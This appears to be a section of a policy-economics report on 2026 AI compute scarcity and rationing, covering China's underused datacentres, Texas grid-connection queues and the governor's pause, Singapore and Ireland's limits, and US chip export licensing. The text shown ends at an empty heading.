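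In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPU capacity was sold out, and Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reported that Anthropic was among the developers short of compute. The shortage continued into October. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5bn because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, and Alphabet was renting capacity from other cloud companies, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

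Forecasts of a glut rest mainly on the scale of the investment. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that if developers build what they have announced, American datacentre investment will average about 2.8% of GDP, compared with 2.4% for the railways between 1865 and 1890 and 0.8% for the telecoms boom around 2000. Heavy building on credit has often ended in financial stress when demand fell short, as it did with both the railways and telecoms. But his projection counts announced projects, and developers announce more sites than they intend to build.

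The reports of a shortage now and the forecasts of a glut later can both be right. A large datacentre takes years to plan and connect, so firms that order one because rents are high today will all open them at about the same time. At the end of September Alphabet had $924bn of future purchase commitments, much of which it would owe even if demand weakened. Investors also worry about a glut. Shares in smaller cloud companies with heavy debts fell sharply in October 2026, while rents for their chips were rising.

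### A race or ordinary demand?

Executives have said openly that they fear underinvesting more than overinvesting. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for surplus infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse. In October 2026 Andy Jassy of Amazon called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that it would not wait, though spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient.

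A firm with no rivals could make most of these remarks, so they don't prove there is a race, though people often treat them as proof. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1bn, brings in $3bn if customers turn out to need it, and is worthless otherwise. A monopolist should build the unit whenever the chance that customers will need it is above one in three. It would therefore be right to build even the most doubtful of these units, which will stand idle about two times in three.

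Now suppose that a firm without enough capacity also loses customers worth another $1bn to a rival. It will build a unit if the chance that it will be needed is above one in four. The extra $1bn is only business taken from the rival, so if the $3bn is also the unit's value to society, rivalry causes firms to build too many units, namely those with a chance between one in four and one in three.

Pichai's reason fits the monopolist, since other uses for the equipment reduce the loss from building too much. Jassy's fits too, because Amazon rents most of its new capacity to customers who are asking for it. Zuckerberg's is closer to a race, because being late does a firm much more harm if a rival is early. Other evidence also suggests that rivals matter. The Business Times reports that investors feared both overspending and falling behind, and that Alphabet announced a new model on the morning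 of its October results to counter the impression that it was behind. None of this shows how many extra chips the firms bought because of their rivals. The executives were also defending their budgets to shareholders, which is a reason to discount their remarks somewhat.

High rents are also inconclusive. Customers wanting more AI could cause them, but developers competing to train the best model would also bid up the price of chips and keep them in use. Better evidence would be how much compute each developer uses for training and how much of that work repeats what rivals have done, but developers rarely publish either.

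### China's idle datacentres

There is much less doubt that capacity stands idle in China. In 2022 the government began "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme that encouraged datacentres in western regions where power is cheap. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese companies raced to stockpile AI chips and build datacentres to house them, according to Sixth Tone. A Reuters investigation published in Malay Mail (2025) found from procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4bn yuan in 2023 to 24.7bn yuan (about $3.6bn) in 2024. By mid-2025, four sources put utilisation at around 20% to 30%. Local governments and investors had cancelled over 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

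Some accounts give a more dramatic figure. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. A similar figure for all datacentres resurfaced in a 2026 report by the bank JPMorgan. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a commentary whose title calls China's compute surplus a false problem, objects that it mixes AI centres with ordinary datacentres and supercomputers. The commentary also distinguishes five things that people call utilisation:

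- how much of the rack space (the cabinets for servers) holds equipment
- how much of the equipment stays switched on
- how hard the chips work when they are on
- how much useful training they complete, after delays and failures
- how much of the capacity brings in paying orders

Planned, installed and used capacity differ widely. In one western centre planned for 1,000 chips, less than half of the rack space held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30% utilisation, so less than 15% of the centre's potential capacity was in use.

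The best national estimate is that users took about 37% of the chip-hours China's AI centres could have supplied in 2025, or 1.4 billion out of 3.8 billion. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) attributes the estimate to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank.

The trouble arose partly because the centres did not suit their customers. Local planners in 2023 and 2024 expected a boom in training large models, but most companies soon found that they only needed to adapt existing models and run them. Running models (inference) works best near users, but many western centres were too slow to respond and missed the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay. Many centres also used a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are hard to combine into one service.

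Meanwhile, the leading AI companies had too little compute. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost every chip in its cloud was in use, and Huxiu describes large Chinese developers renting capacity in South-East Asia because they could not get enough advanced chips at home. H100s were not cheap to rent in China either. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* records an October 2026 offer of about 14.6 yuan ($2.14) per GPU-hour on a five-year lease, and shorter leases in China cost more per hour.

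### Beijing's response

In 2025 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), reviewed the whole sector. It banned local governments from joining small computing projects and tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March. According to a source quoted by Reuters, new projects would have to show an agreement with a buyer and meet a minimum utilisation rate. The industry ministry separately announced a network to link computing centres across the country, with common standards due by 2026 (Gong (2025), in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). One of the ministry's advisers said a state-run cloud would then sell the spare capacity.

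The network has not yet absorbed much of the surplus. By the end of 2025, a national trial platform could schedule 110,000 petaflops (1 petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations a second) of computing power, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is equivalent to about 7% of the country's AI capacity at the time, 1.59 million petaflops.

Datacentre building continued. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties were still competing for datacentres in July 2026. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, had just announced a 100bn-yuan computing park. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 Chasa, 2026) reports that China's AI capacity at the end of September was 146% higher than a year before.

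Demand has grown quickly too, and some of the new capacity is clearly useful. A Tencent manager said in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. At the same conference, reported in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), another executive said surplus and shortage existed at the same time because chips were of the wrong type, in the wrong place, or free at the wrong hours.

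### Missing entitlements, subsidies or bad forecasts?

Bad forecasts explain much of what China built in 2023 and 2024. Private investors expected the same boom in training as officials did, and they also lost money. Bad forecasts are a less convincing explanation for what happened next. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported experts' warnings of a glut in October 2024. State investment rose tenfold that year, and local governments were still announcing centres almost two years after the warnings.

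Huxiu attributes this to officials and companies judging success differently. The central government wanted China to be self-sufficient in computing. Local officials needed to show progress, and they could point to a datacentre's budget, number of racks and opening ceremony. Their superiors assessed them on investment and installed capacity, while operators make money only from the chip-hours they sell. State-backed companies put up much of the money, and builders expected government bodies and state-owned firms to become customers, so losses did little to discourage new projects.

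Missing entitlements to compute had little to do with China's overbuilding. No Chinese rule divided a fixed total according to how much each city had built. Cities did compete for their superiors' approval, which Huxiu likens to a tournament, and this is close to the contest for shares described earlier. But they were competing for political credit, which officials earned for building a centre whether or not anyone used it. Exclusive rights to compute would not have changed that, but assessing officials on the chip-hours sold might have.

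Some of the subsidised centres were useful. American cloud companies outspend the largest Chinese ones by about eight to one, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests this is partly because Chinese technology firms rely as much on state-backed datacentres as on their own. The national averages hide a wide gap between those centres and the ones built where no customer wanted them.

### Would licences have helped?

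China's industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by June 2025, but the licences came with no cap and the surplus still grew. The NDRC's later conditions are more promising because a centre that must have a buyer before construction is less likely to stand empty. However, the rule achieves little if the buyer is another state body that has no use for the compute.

American firms had no surplus of datacentre capacity in 2026. Chips were scarce, and firms were still earning money from old ones. Whether the new chips will pay for themselves depends on AI revenue several years from now. A licensing authority would have no better way of predicting that revenue than the companies do. If it refused permits during the shortage, rents would rise further and the gains would go to firms that already own chips.

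Licensing would be easier to justify as a remedy if rivalry were producing a large excess of training compute, but nobody has measured such an excess. These figures also don't show that licensing would cause overbuilding, because no American rule yet allocates compute by installed capacity. But if a government announced a cap on total training compute without dividing it among companies, those that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars in a year could very quickly start building to claim a share.

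## What happens when grid connections and building permission are rationed?

Developers in Texas have already rushed to claim scarce grid connections. By August 2026 they had asked the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to connect projects that would draw a total of 474 gigawatts. The most power that ERCOT's customers have ever drawn at once is 91 gigawatts. Datacentres made up about 90% of the requested power, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that the queue held more than 1,800 projects.

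Officials expect that many of these projects will never be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's electricity regulator, the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT still has to decide which applications are credible, because other customers may have to pay for power lines that utilities build to datacentres that never open.

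### From application to power

A developer finds a site and applies to the utility that owns the local wires. The utility studies whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load, and what it would have to add. The developer then signs a connection agreement, puts up money and waits for the utility to build. Before the datacentre may draw power, ERCOT checks it in a quarterly assessment of the grid's stability. Projects in the August assessment, for example, can switch on between January and March, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The developer also needs environmental permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

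Until 2026 utilities studied applications one at a time. Each study assumed that certain neighbouring projects would go ahead, so the utility often had to redo it when one of them changed. Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed "Batch Zero" Process* attributes much of the backlog to these repeated studies. In June the commission approved a replacement called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all qualifying projects of 75 megawatts or more together and divides the available grid capacity among them. Under the March draft, ERCOT would tell each developer how much power its project could have in each year from 2028 to 2032. The study results are due in April 2027 and the plan for new transmission lines that autumn. Applications for the next batch should open in summer 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), so a developer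 that misses one batch loses a year or more.

### What a year's delay costs

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate the cost of such a delay with a financial model built at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They model a new 100-megawatt American datacentre full of Nvidia's GB200 chips over 12 years of operation and estimate its lifetime value at roughly $10bn. They then change one assumption at a time.

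| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178m |
| Six-month delay | $353m |
| One-year delay | $543m |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877m |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441m |
| State tax incentives end | $338m |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172m |

At full capacity the datacentre takes in nearly $200m a month, so opening a year late postpones about $2.4bn of revenue. The owner loses much less than that, presumably because it collects most of the money later. The chips are the most expensive part and usually arrive near the end of construction, so they seldom sit idle during a delay. Even so, a company should be willing to pay double the normal price of electricity to get its datacentre running a year sooner. This helps explain why developers install their own gas turbines.

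Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the ranking more than the dollar figures, and they call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. The model also assumes that only one datacentre is delayed at a time. If a government delays many at once, compute becomes scarcer and owners of running datacentres can charge more, so competitors gain part of what the delayed firms lose. Multiplying $543m by the number of stalled projects would therefore overstate the cost to the industry as a whole.

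### Why requested megawatts are not built megawatts

Developers commonly request grid connections at several sites and choose one later, when they know how soon each could connect and at what cost, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*. ERCOT nevertheless counted all of these requests in its forecasts.

Suppose a developer wants one datacentre of 500 megawatts, and each possible site has a 40% chance of a timely connection. If every site fails, the datacentre opens a year late, which at Carnegie's rate costs $2.7bn. One application gives a 40% chance of avoiding the loss, two give 64% and four give 87%. The fourth application adds less than nine percentage points, but that is still worth about $235m. If each application costs only $100,000, the developer gains by adding sites until it has 19. The queue would then show 9,500 megawatts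 for a firm that intends to build 500. (Land and engineers cost money too, so nobody would really go that far.)

A speculator without a customer has a similar incentive to apply. If the connection comes through, it can sell the site to a developer in a hurry, and if not, it has lost little. A rush of applications wastes studies and time, whereas the contest for shares of a cap wastes chips.

ERCOT's provisional sorting in September shows how much of the Texas queue was at an early stage.

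| Group | Projects | Gigawatts | Average size (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load: already studied enough | 204 | 66.4 | 325 |
| Studied load: goes into the Batch Zero study | 158 | 127.9 | 809 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 | 810 |

The least advanced projects are also much larger on average. Some applicants may be exaggerating, but newer designs are also bigger, and the averages can't show how much each contributes. An excluded project isn't necessarily fictitious either, because it can apply to a later batch. Requests from the 362 remaining projects still total about twice the record peak, so ERCOT will have to ration capacity even among applicants that met its conditions. Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, gives a slightly lower total for these projects, 191.8 gigawatts.

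### Making applicants commit

The Texas Legislature set the state's main entry conditions in a 2025 law, *S.B. No. 6*. It covers new or expanded connections where a site's total load would exceed a threshold, normally 75 megawatts. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they own, lease or otherwise control the site, and offer financial security. They must also tell the utility about any similar request in Texas that could lead them to drop this one, but they need not disclose requests in other states.

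Deposits are the most direct way to discourage duplicate applications. By 24 July 2026 most large projects had to post $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $25m per site for the 500-megawatt developer. If it lost the full deposit on every site it didn't use, it would apply for eight sites instead of 19. Limiting it to two would take a deposit of nearly $800,000 per megawatt. The exact numbers depend on the assumed odds, but $50,000 is only about 1% of what a year is worth in Carnegie's model.

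The threat also depends on how much of the security is refunded. Under a draft rule, a developer that withdrew or missed its milestones would have lost 80% of whatever security was left after costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that legislators and others objected. They had a point, because a developer that has already posted the money has a reason to keep a doomed project in the queue for as long as the milestones allow. A penalty that starts low and rises over time would deter applications less but encourage earlier exits. The final rule in September gave developers longer deadlines and dropped a separate non-refundable fee, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*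 (2026).

Requiring proof of site control, meaning the right to use the land, removes applications from developers who have no such right. It costs serious developers little, since they need the land anyway. It does much less to stop a large company from leasing land in five places and applying for each.

**Use-it-or-lose-it deadlines** can take capacity away from developers that don't use it. The 2025 law requires the commission to decide when capacity may pass to someone else, and a standard contract proposed in November would let ERCOT reallocate it in certain cases. Deadlines discourage hoarding but can cause some overbuilding, because a firm about to lose 200 megawatts may install chips before it has customers for them. The draft refund rule added to this incentive by returning the full deposit only after five years of operation at the contracted peak.

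A developer with surplus capacity would have less reason to hoard it if the developer could sell its place in the queue. The commission's staff have asked whether the standard contract should forbid developers to transfer the contract. A ban would make speculation less profitable, though a buyer might get around it by purchasing the company that holds the contract. A ban would also make it harder for capacity to reach a firm that is ready to use it.

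**Flexible connections** can let more datacentres share the same lines. Batch Zero offers a separate path to users who let ERCOT cut their supply when nearby lines are congested. This suits work that can pause, such as some training, better than serving customers' requests. The 2025 law also requires most large users that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets utilities cut them off in an emergency.

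Texas does not auction connections. An auction would make the winners pay what a connection is worth, and it would probably deter most speculators, because they would have to pay before finding a buyer. The money could go towards other customers' bills. But 100 megawatts at one substation is no use to a bidder who needs power at another, so ERCOT would have to run many local auctions, some with a single bidder. The law does require ERCOT to buy reductions in demand from large users before an expected emergency, and it will use bidding to do so.

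Other American utilities are adding similar conditions. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) cites a count of at least 38 special tariffs for large users since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Many make customers pay for reserved power whether or not they use it. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found most grid operators' rules for large users insufficient and told the operators to write their own. Federal regulators had already directed PJM, the country's largest regional grid operator, to clarify its rules for datacentres beside power plants.

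### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every datacentre seeking a connection and told regulators to approve no more until it was finished. One reason he gave was that some datacentres had ignored a survey of their water and power use (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped letting datacentres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

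The order had large exemptions for the approximately 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid and for datacentres that generate all their own power and so need no connection. Attention therefore turned to on-site gas turbines, which IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes as the remaining workaround. On 21 September Abbott partly blocked this workaround by telling the environmental agency to halt permits for datacentres as well.

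The permit halt ended on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24bn SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). The grid pause outlasted the permit halt, and by 28 November National Law Review could find no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss the results a week later.

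There is little evidence that the pause had reduced capacity by then. ERCOT knew of six projects due to connect between January and March 2027, and perhaps 17 more by June. It sought to keep them in its stability assessments so that they could still meet their dates if they passed the audit. Projects due to switch on in late 2026 had no such arrangement and had to wait. Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene, OpenAI's large Texas campus, were finished. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, three months into the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

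The pause probably raised the value of sites that could already draw power. At Carnegie's rate, a three-month head start is worth about $178m for a 100-megawatt datacentre. Sale prices would be better evidence than a model, but Texas developers seldom publish them.

The audit did produce information. Depp reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered the earlier survey, whereas 95% of the audited projects had replied to ERCOT by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The survey and the audit used different lists and questions, but the threat of losing a connection surely raised the response rate. When ERCOT asked the same developers to let it publish their individual answers, with no penalty for refusing, only six projects agreed.

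ERCOT may not have needed to stop connections to get the replies. It had already planned to verify applicants' claims during the Batch Zero study, and its rules let it remove any project that lied or failed to answer. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that the governor's order moved this check to the start of the process. The state could have kept the audit and the penalty while studies continued.

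### Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new datacentres in 2019, when datacentres used about 7% of its electricity. In 2022 it began to allow new ones again, but rationed them. That July the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority invited proposals for a pilot round of about 60 megawatts. They asked for very efficient buildings, in which cooling and other overheads used at most 0.3 units of power for every unit that reached the computers. They also judged what each project would add to the economy and to Singapore's international connections.

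The agencies received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 chose four, from Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner ByteDance. The winners shared about 80 megawatts, less than the single datacentre in Carnegie's model. A second round opened in December 2025 for at least 200 megawatts and asked applicants to get at least half of their power from green sources.

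Each winner received a roughly fixed quota. The agencies could reject duplicates and speculators by reading the proposals, which would be hard in a queue of 1,800. But because nobody bid money, the winners kept much of the scarcity value, except what they gave up through promised investment and efficiency. Preparing those promises also took work, and most applicants got nothing in return.

The research firm DC Byte put datacentre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, at around 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1.3 gigawatts in 2024, although most of the later figure was still planned or under construction. Singapore's limits clearly pushed some of this development over the border, as customers wanted to be close to Singapore's network cables, but Johor's cheap land and power would have attracted some of it anyway. In Singapore, brokers found only about 1% of datacentre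 space vacant in 2024, and rents were among the highest in the world. The policy thus reduced building in Singapore and enriched owners who had built there before 2019.

Ireland restricted connections more selectively. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to judge proposed datacentres by their location, how flexibly they could use power, and whether they brought their own generation. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then signalled that Dublin would get almost no new connections until 2028. Datacentres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because developers with older contracts kept expanding into the capacity they had already secured. A policy adopted in December 2025 reopened connections to new applicants that provide generation or storage to match their demand. These applicants are also expected to get most of their annual electricity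 from new Irish renewables. New entrants therefore bear costs that holders of older contracts largely avoid.

### Does a moratorium only move the building?

Supporters of moratoria argue that a pause gives a government time to write rules before developers sign decades-long contracts. They also argue that it can stop households from paying for lines to datacentres that never open, and that it gives officials leverage over companies that would otherwise ignore them. Local objections about noise and water can also be reasonable even if a project makes sense nationally. In a July 2026 poll that Depp cites, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI datacentre in their community.

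Depp mainly objects that demand for computing continues despite a local ban, so the datacentre and its tax payments go elsewhere. He adds that a moratorium doesn't add power plants or help identify which applications are genuine. He would prefer deposits, milestones and charges for the costs each datacentre causes.

The evidence from Johor supports his view on relocation, and Carnegie's model makes it plausible elsewhere. The model assumes that an American datacentre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates. If every American project took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth of the ten countries in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Ireland is weaker support for his view, because firms with contracts expanded where they were. The Texas audit is partly evidence against his view on information, although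 the penalty for not responding probably had more effect than the pause.

Whether relocation defeats a moratorium depends on what the moratorium is for. If a town wants to protect its water supply, the moratorium succeeds when the datacentre moves to a wetter county. If the datacentre moves only a few miles, customers elsewhere on the same grid may gain nothing. A government that wanted to reduce the world's training compute would achieve very little with a moratorium unless the alternative sites were much slower or more expensive.

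American moratoria are too recent to show which effect dominates. New York began a one-year halt on permits for the largest datacentres in July 2026. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Pennsylvania's House chose conditions over a ban, voting 134 to 68 to write the governor's voluntary standards for datacentres into law, but the Senate did not act.

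Texas may go further. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium after she takes office on 19 January 2027, and legislators have already filed several bills to restrict datacentres. Developers who expect a halt have a strong incentive to secure permits and connections before it begins. If she exempts projects that already have permits and connections, their developers will also face fewer new competitors in Texas.

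## What have licences for exporting AI chips done to capacity and competition?

Since October 2022, anyone selling the most advanced American AI chips to China has needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A year later, BIS extended the requirement to sales to most of the Middle East and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The controls are meant to keep computing power from rival states, not to prevent overbuilding. Still, export licensing is the nearest any government has come to rationing AI compute, and officials have tried several ways of doing it.

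BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule divided the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before the Biden administration left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries, such as Japan and Germany, could buy unlimited numbers of chips. BIS would normally refuse applications for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country, from India to Switzerland, received a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing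 performance), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), and up to twice that if its government made security commitments to the United States. The allocation was meant to last until the end of 2027.

Companies could avoid the national allocation by getting their own authorisation. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds. A universal authorisation let American and allied companies build in most of the world without further licences. The holder had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. American holders also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. A national authorisation let a company build up to a stated scale in one particular country.

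| Buyer | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in an allied country, unless its parent is in an embargoed one | None | Unlimited |
| Cloud company with universal authorisation and 2 million chips worldwide | 7% in any one non-allied country | 140,000 in each |
| Company with national authorisation | A ceiling for each company in each country, rising until the end of 2027 | About 320,000 |
| All other firms in a non-allied country, together | 790 million TPP | About 50,000 |
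| Small buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year, with no licence | About 1,700 a year |

The five largest owners had an average of roughly two million chips each at the end of 2025. With 7% of that total, or 140,000 chips, one such company could have put almost three times as many chips into Malaysia as all of the country's unauthorised firms could have bought between them. A small cloud company with 20,000 chips worldwide would have gained much less from the same authorisation. Its 7% would have come to 1,400 chips, fewer than it could have exported to one small buyer without any paperwork.

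The authorised companies had something close to an exclusive entitlement, since nobody else could use up their allowance. The unauthorised firms shared a single national cap. BIS would have approved their applications by default until the cap was reached, so they would have had good reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed, as developers did in Texas.

An authorised company could also have raised its allowance in a country by installing more chips elsewhere. Once it had reached the 7% limit in Malaysia, it would have had to install about 133,000 chips in other countries to add another 10,000 there. No company would do that just to expand in Malaysia, so the rule would hardly have caused overbuilding in this way. But it would have rewarded companies that were already expanding fast at home.

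The default allocation was the same for every country, so India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. The rule also gave Iceland no way to sell its surplus to India.

### A rule nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That week BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The older licence requirements for China and the Middle East stayed in force. The rule's national allocations never constrained any firm, so all claims about their effects are predictions.

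Under the rule's arithmetic, large American cloud companies would have gained an advantage if BIS had granted them authorisations. The chip industry's forecasts needed more assumptions. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that the rule would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology, as reported in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. For that to happen, countries short of American chips would have needed another supplier, and in 2025 China could not make enough advanced chips for itself. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule an anti-China measure in name only, since it controlled sales worldwide.

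BIS later adopted much of this criticism. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) summarises BIS's reasons for dropping the rule, which included the burden on industry and resentment among partners placed in a second tier.

The four months between publication and the compliance date may have prompted buyers in countries facing an allocation to import chips before it applied. But demand for chips was rising everywhere at the time, so any early rush is hard to detect.

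### Quotas by negotiation in the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. In May 2025 it reached agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for large exports to selected users, with strict security and reporting conditions, according to Mondaq (2026). Under preliminary terms reported in the press, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE also promised to finance American datacentres at least as large as its own.

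Chip exports lagged behind the announcements because BIS still had to license them. Microsoft already held some licences from the Biden years and received more in September for its UAE datacentres. G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to wait until November, when each got permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

G42's single permission, for 35,000 of these chips, comes to about 1.9 billion TPP on the per-chip figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have set aside for all the unauthorised buyers in the UAE. A negotiated quota like this benefits the company that gets it, but smaller Emirati firms have no share and no published criteria for earning one.

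In March 2026 officials considered turning the bargain into a general rule. Under a draft, a foreign buyer wanting about 200,000 chips or more could have needed its government to invest in American datacentres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month. An investment condition works like a price paid in kind, and it would have favoured countries with large sovereign wealth funds over countries with good uses for the chips. Anyone outside the negotiations would also have found it hard to tell how high the price was.

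### Sales to China and priority for American buyers

In December 2025 the administration approved sales to China of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. Under conditions that BIS published in January 2026, a seller could send China no more than half as much of a product as it had sold to customers in the United States. Sellers also had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American orders needed.

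The cap on Nvidia's H200 sales to China rose by one chip for every two sold in the United States, so neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers could know the exact limit in advance.

Congress had considered a more direct form of priority. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. The Senate put it into its 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out. Amazon and Microsoft supported the proposal. Nvidia opposed it and said it never deprived American customers to serve others.

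Giving American buyers priority doesn't change how many chips factories can make. During a shortage it moves those buyers up the queue, and the companies that can afford the largest orders gain most. Once chips are plentiful, it makes no difference. An American startup that can't afford a cluster would gain only if the cloud companies' extra supply lowered the price of renting chips.

Washington allowed some H200 shipments to China, which The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes as limited. The small volume is poor evidence of how much the licence conditions restricted sales, because the Chinese government was also discouraging companies from buying the chips.

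### The interim rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent computing capacity. BIS had long advised that its rules covered only goods, software and technology, and that providing computing capacity was a service. A company in Beijing that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could therefore use them in a datacentre in Malaysia.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign datacentre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit applies to one site, or to several sites that work together as one. It also covers chips already installed. If an operator in Johor starts renting its existing chips to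 a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Datacentres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of compute. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, would exceed it. A site with 758 H100s needs about one megawatt and would take more than three and a half years to complete the example training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese developer could rent just under the limit in each of a dozen unconnected datacentres and use them to answer many customers' requests, but it could not easily combine them for one large training run.

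A supplier has to find out who its customer's customers are, and who owns them. If the datacentre's operator won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The rule exempts compute used only for recommending products or content. It does not cover datacentres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach forbidden users. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate licence requirement now applies to the UAE, with an exception for companies the government has already approved.

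The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its national allocations, company authorisations and small buyer's allowance of 1,700 chips a year. BIS will decide applications under the new rule case by case. A Malaysian firm therefore no longer faces a national total that rivals could use up before it applies, but it also has no stated quantity to rely on.

### Where the capacity went

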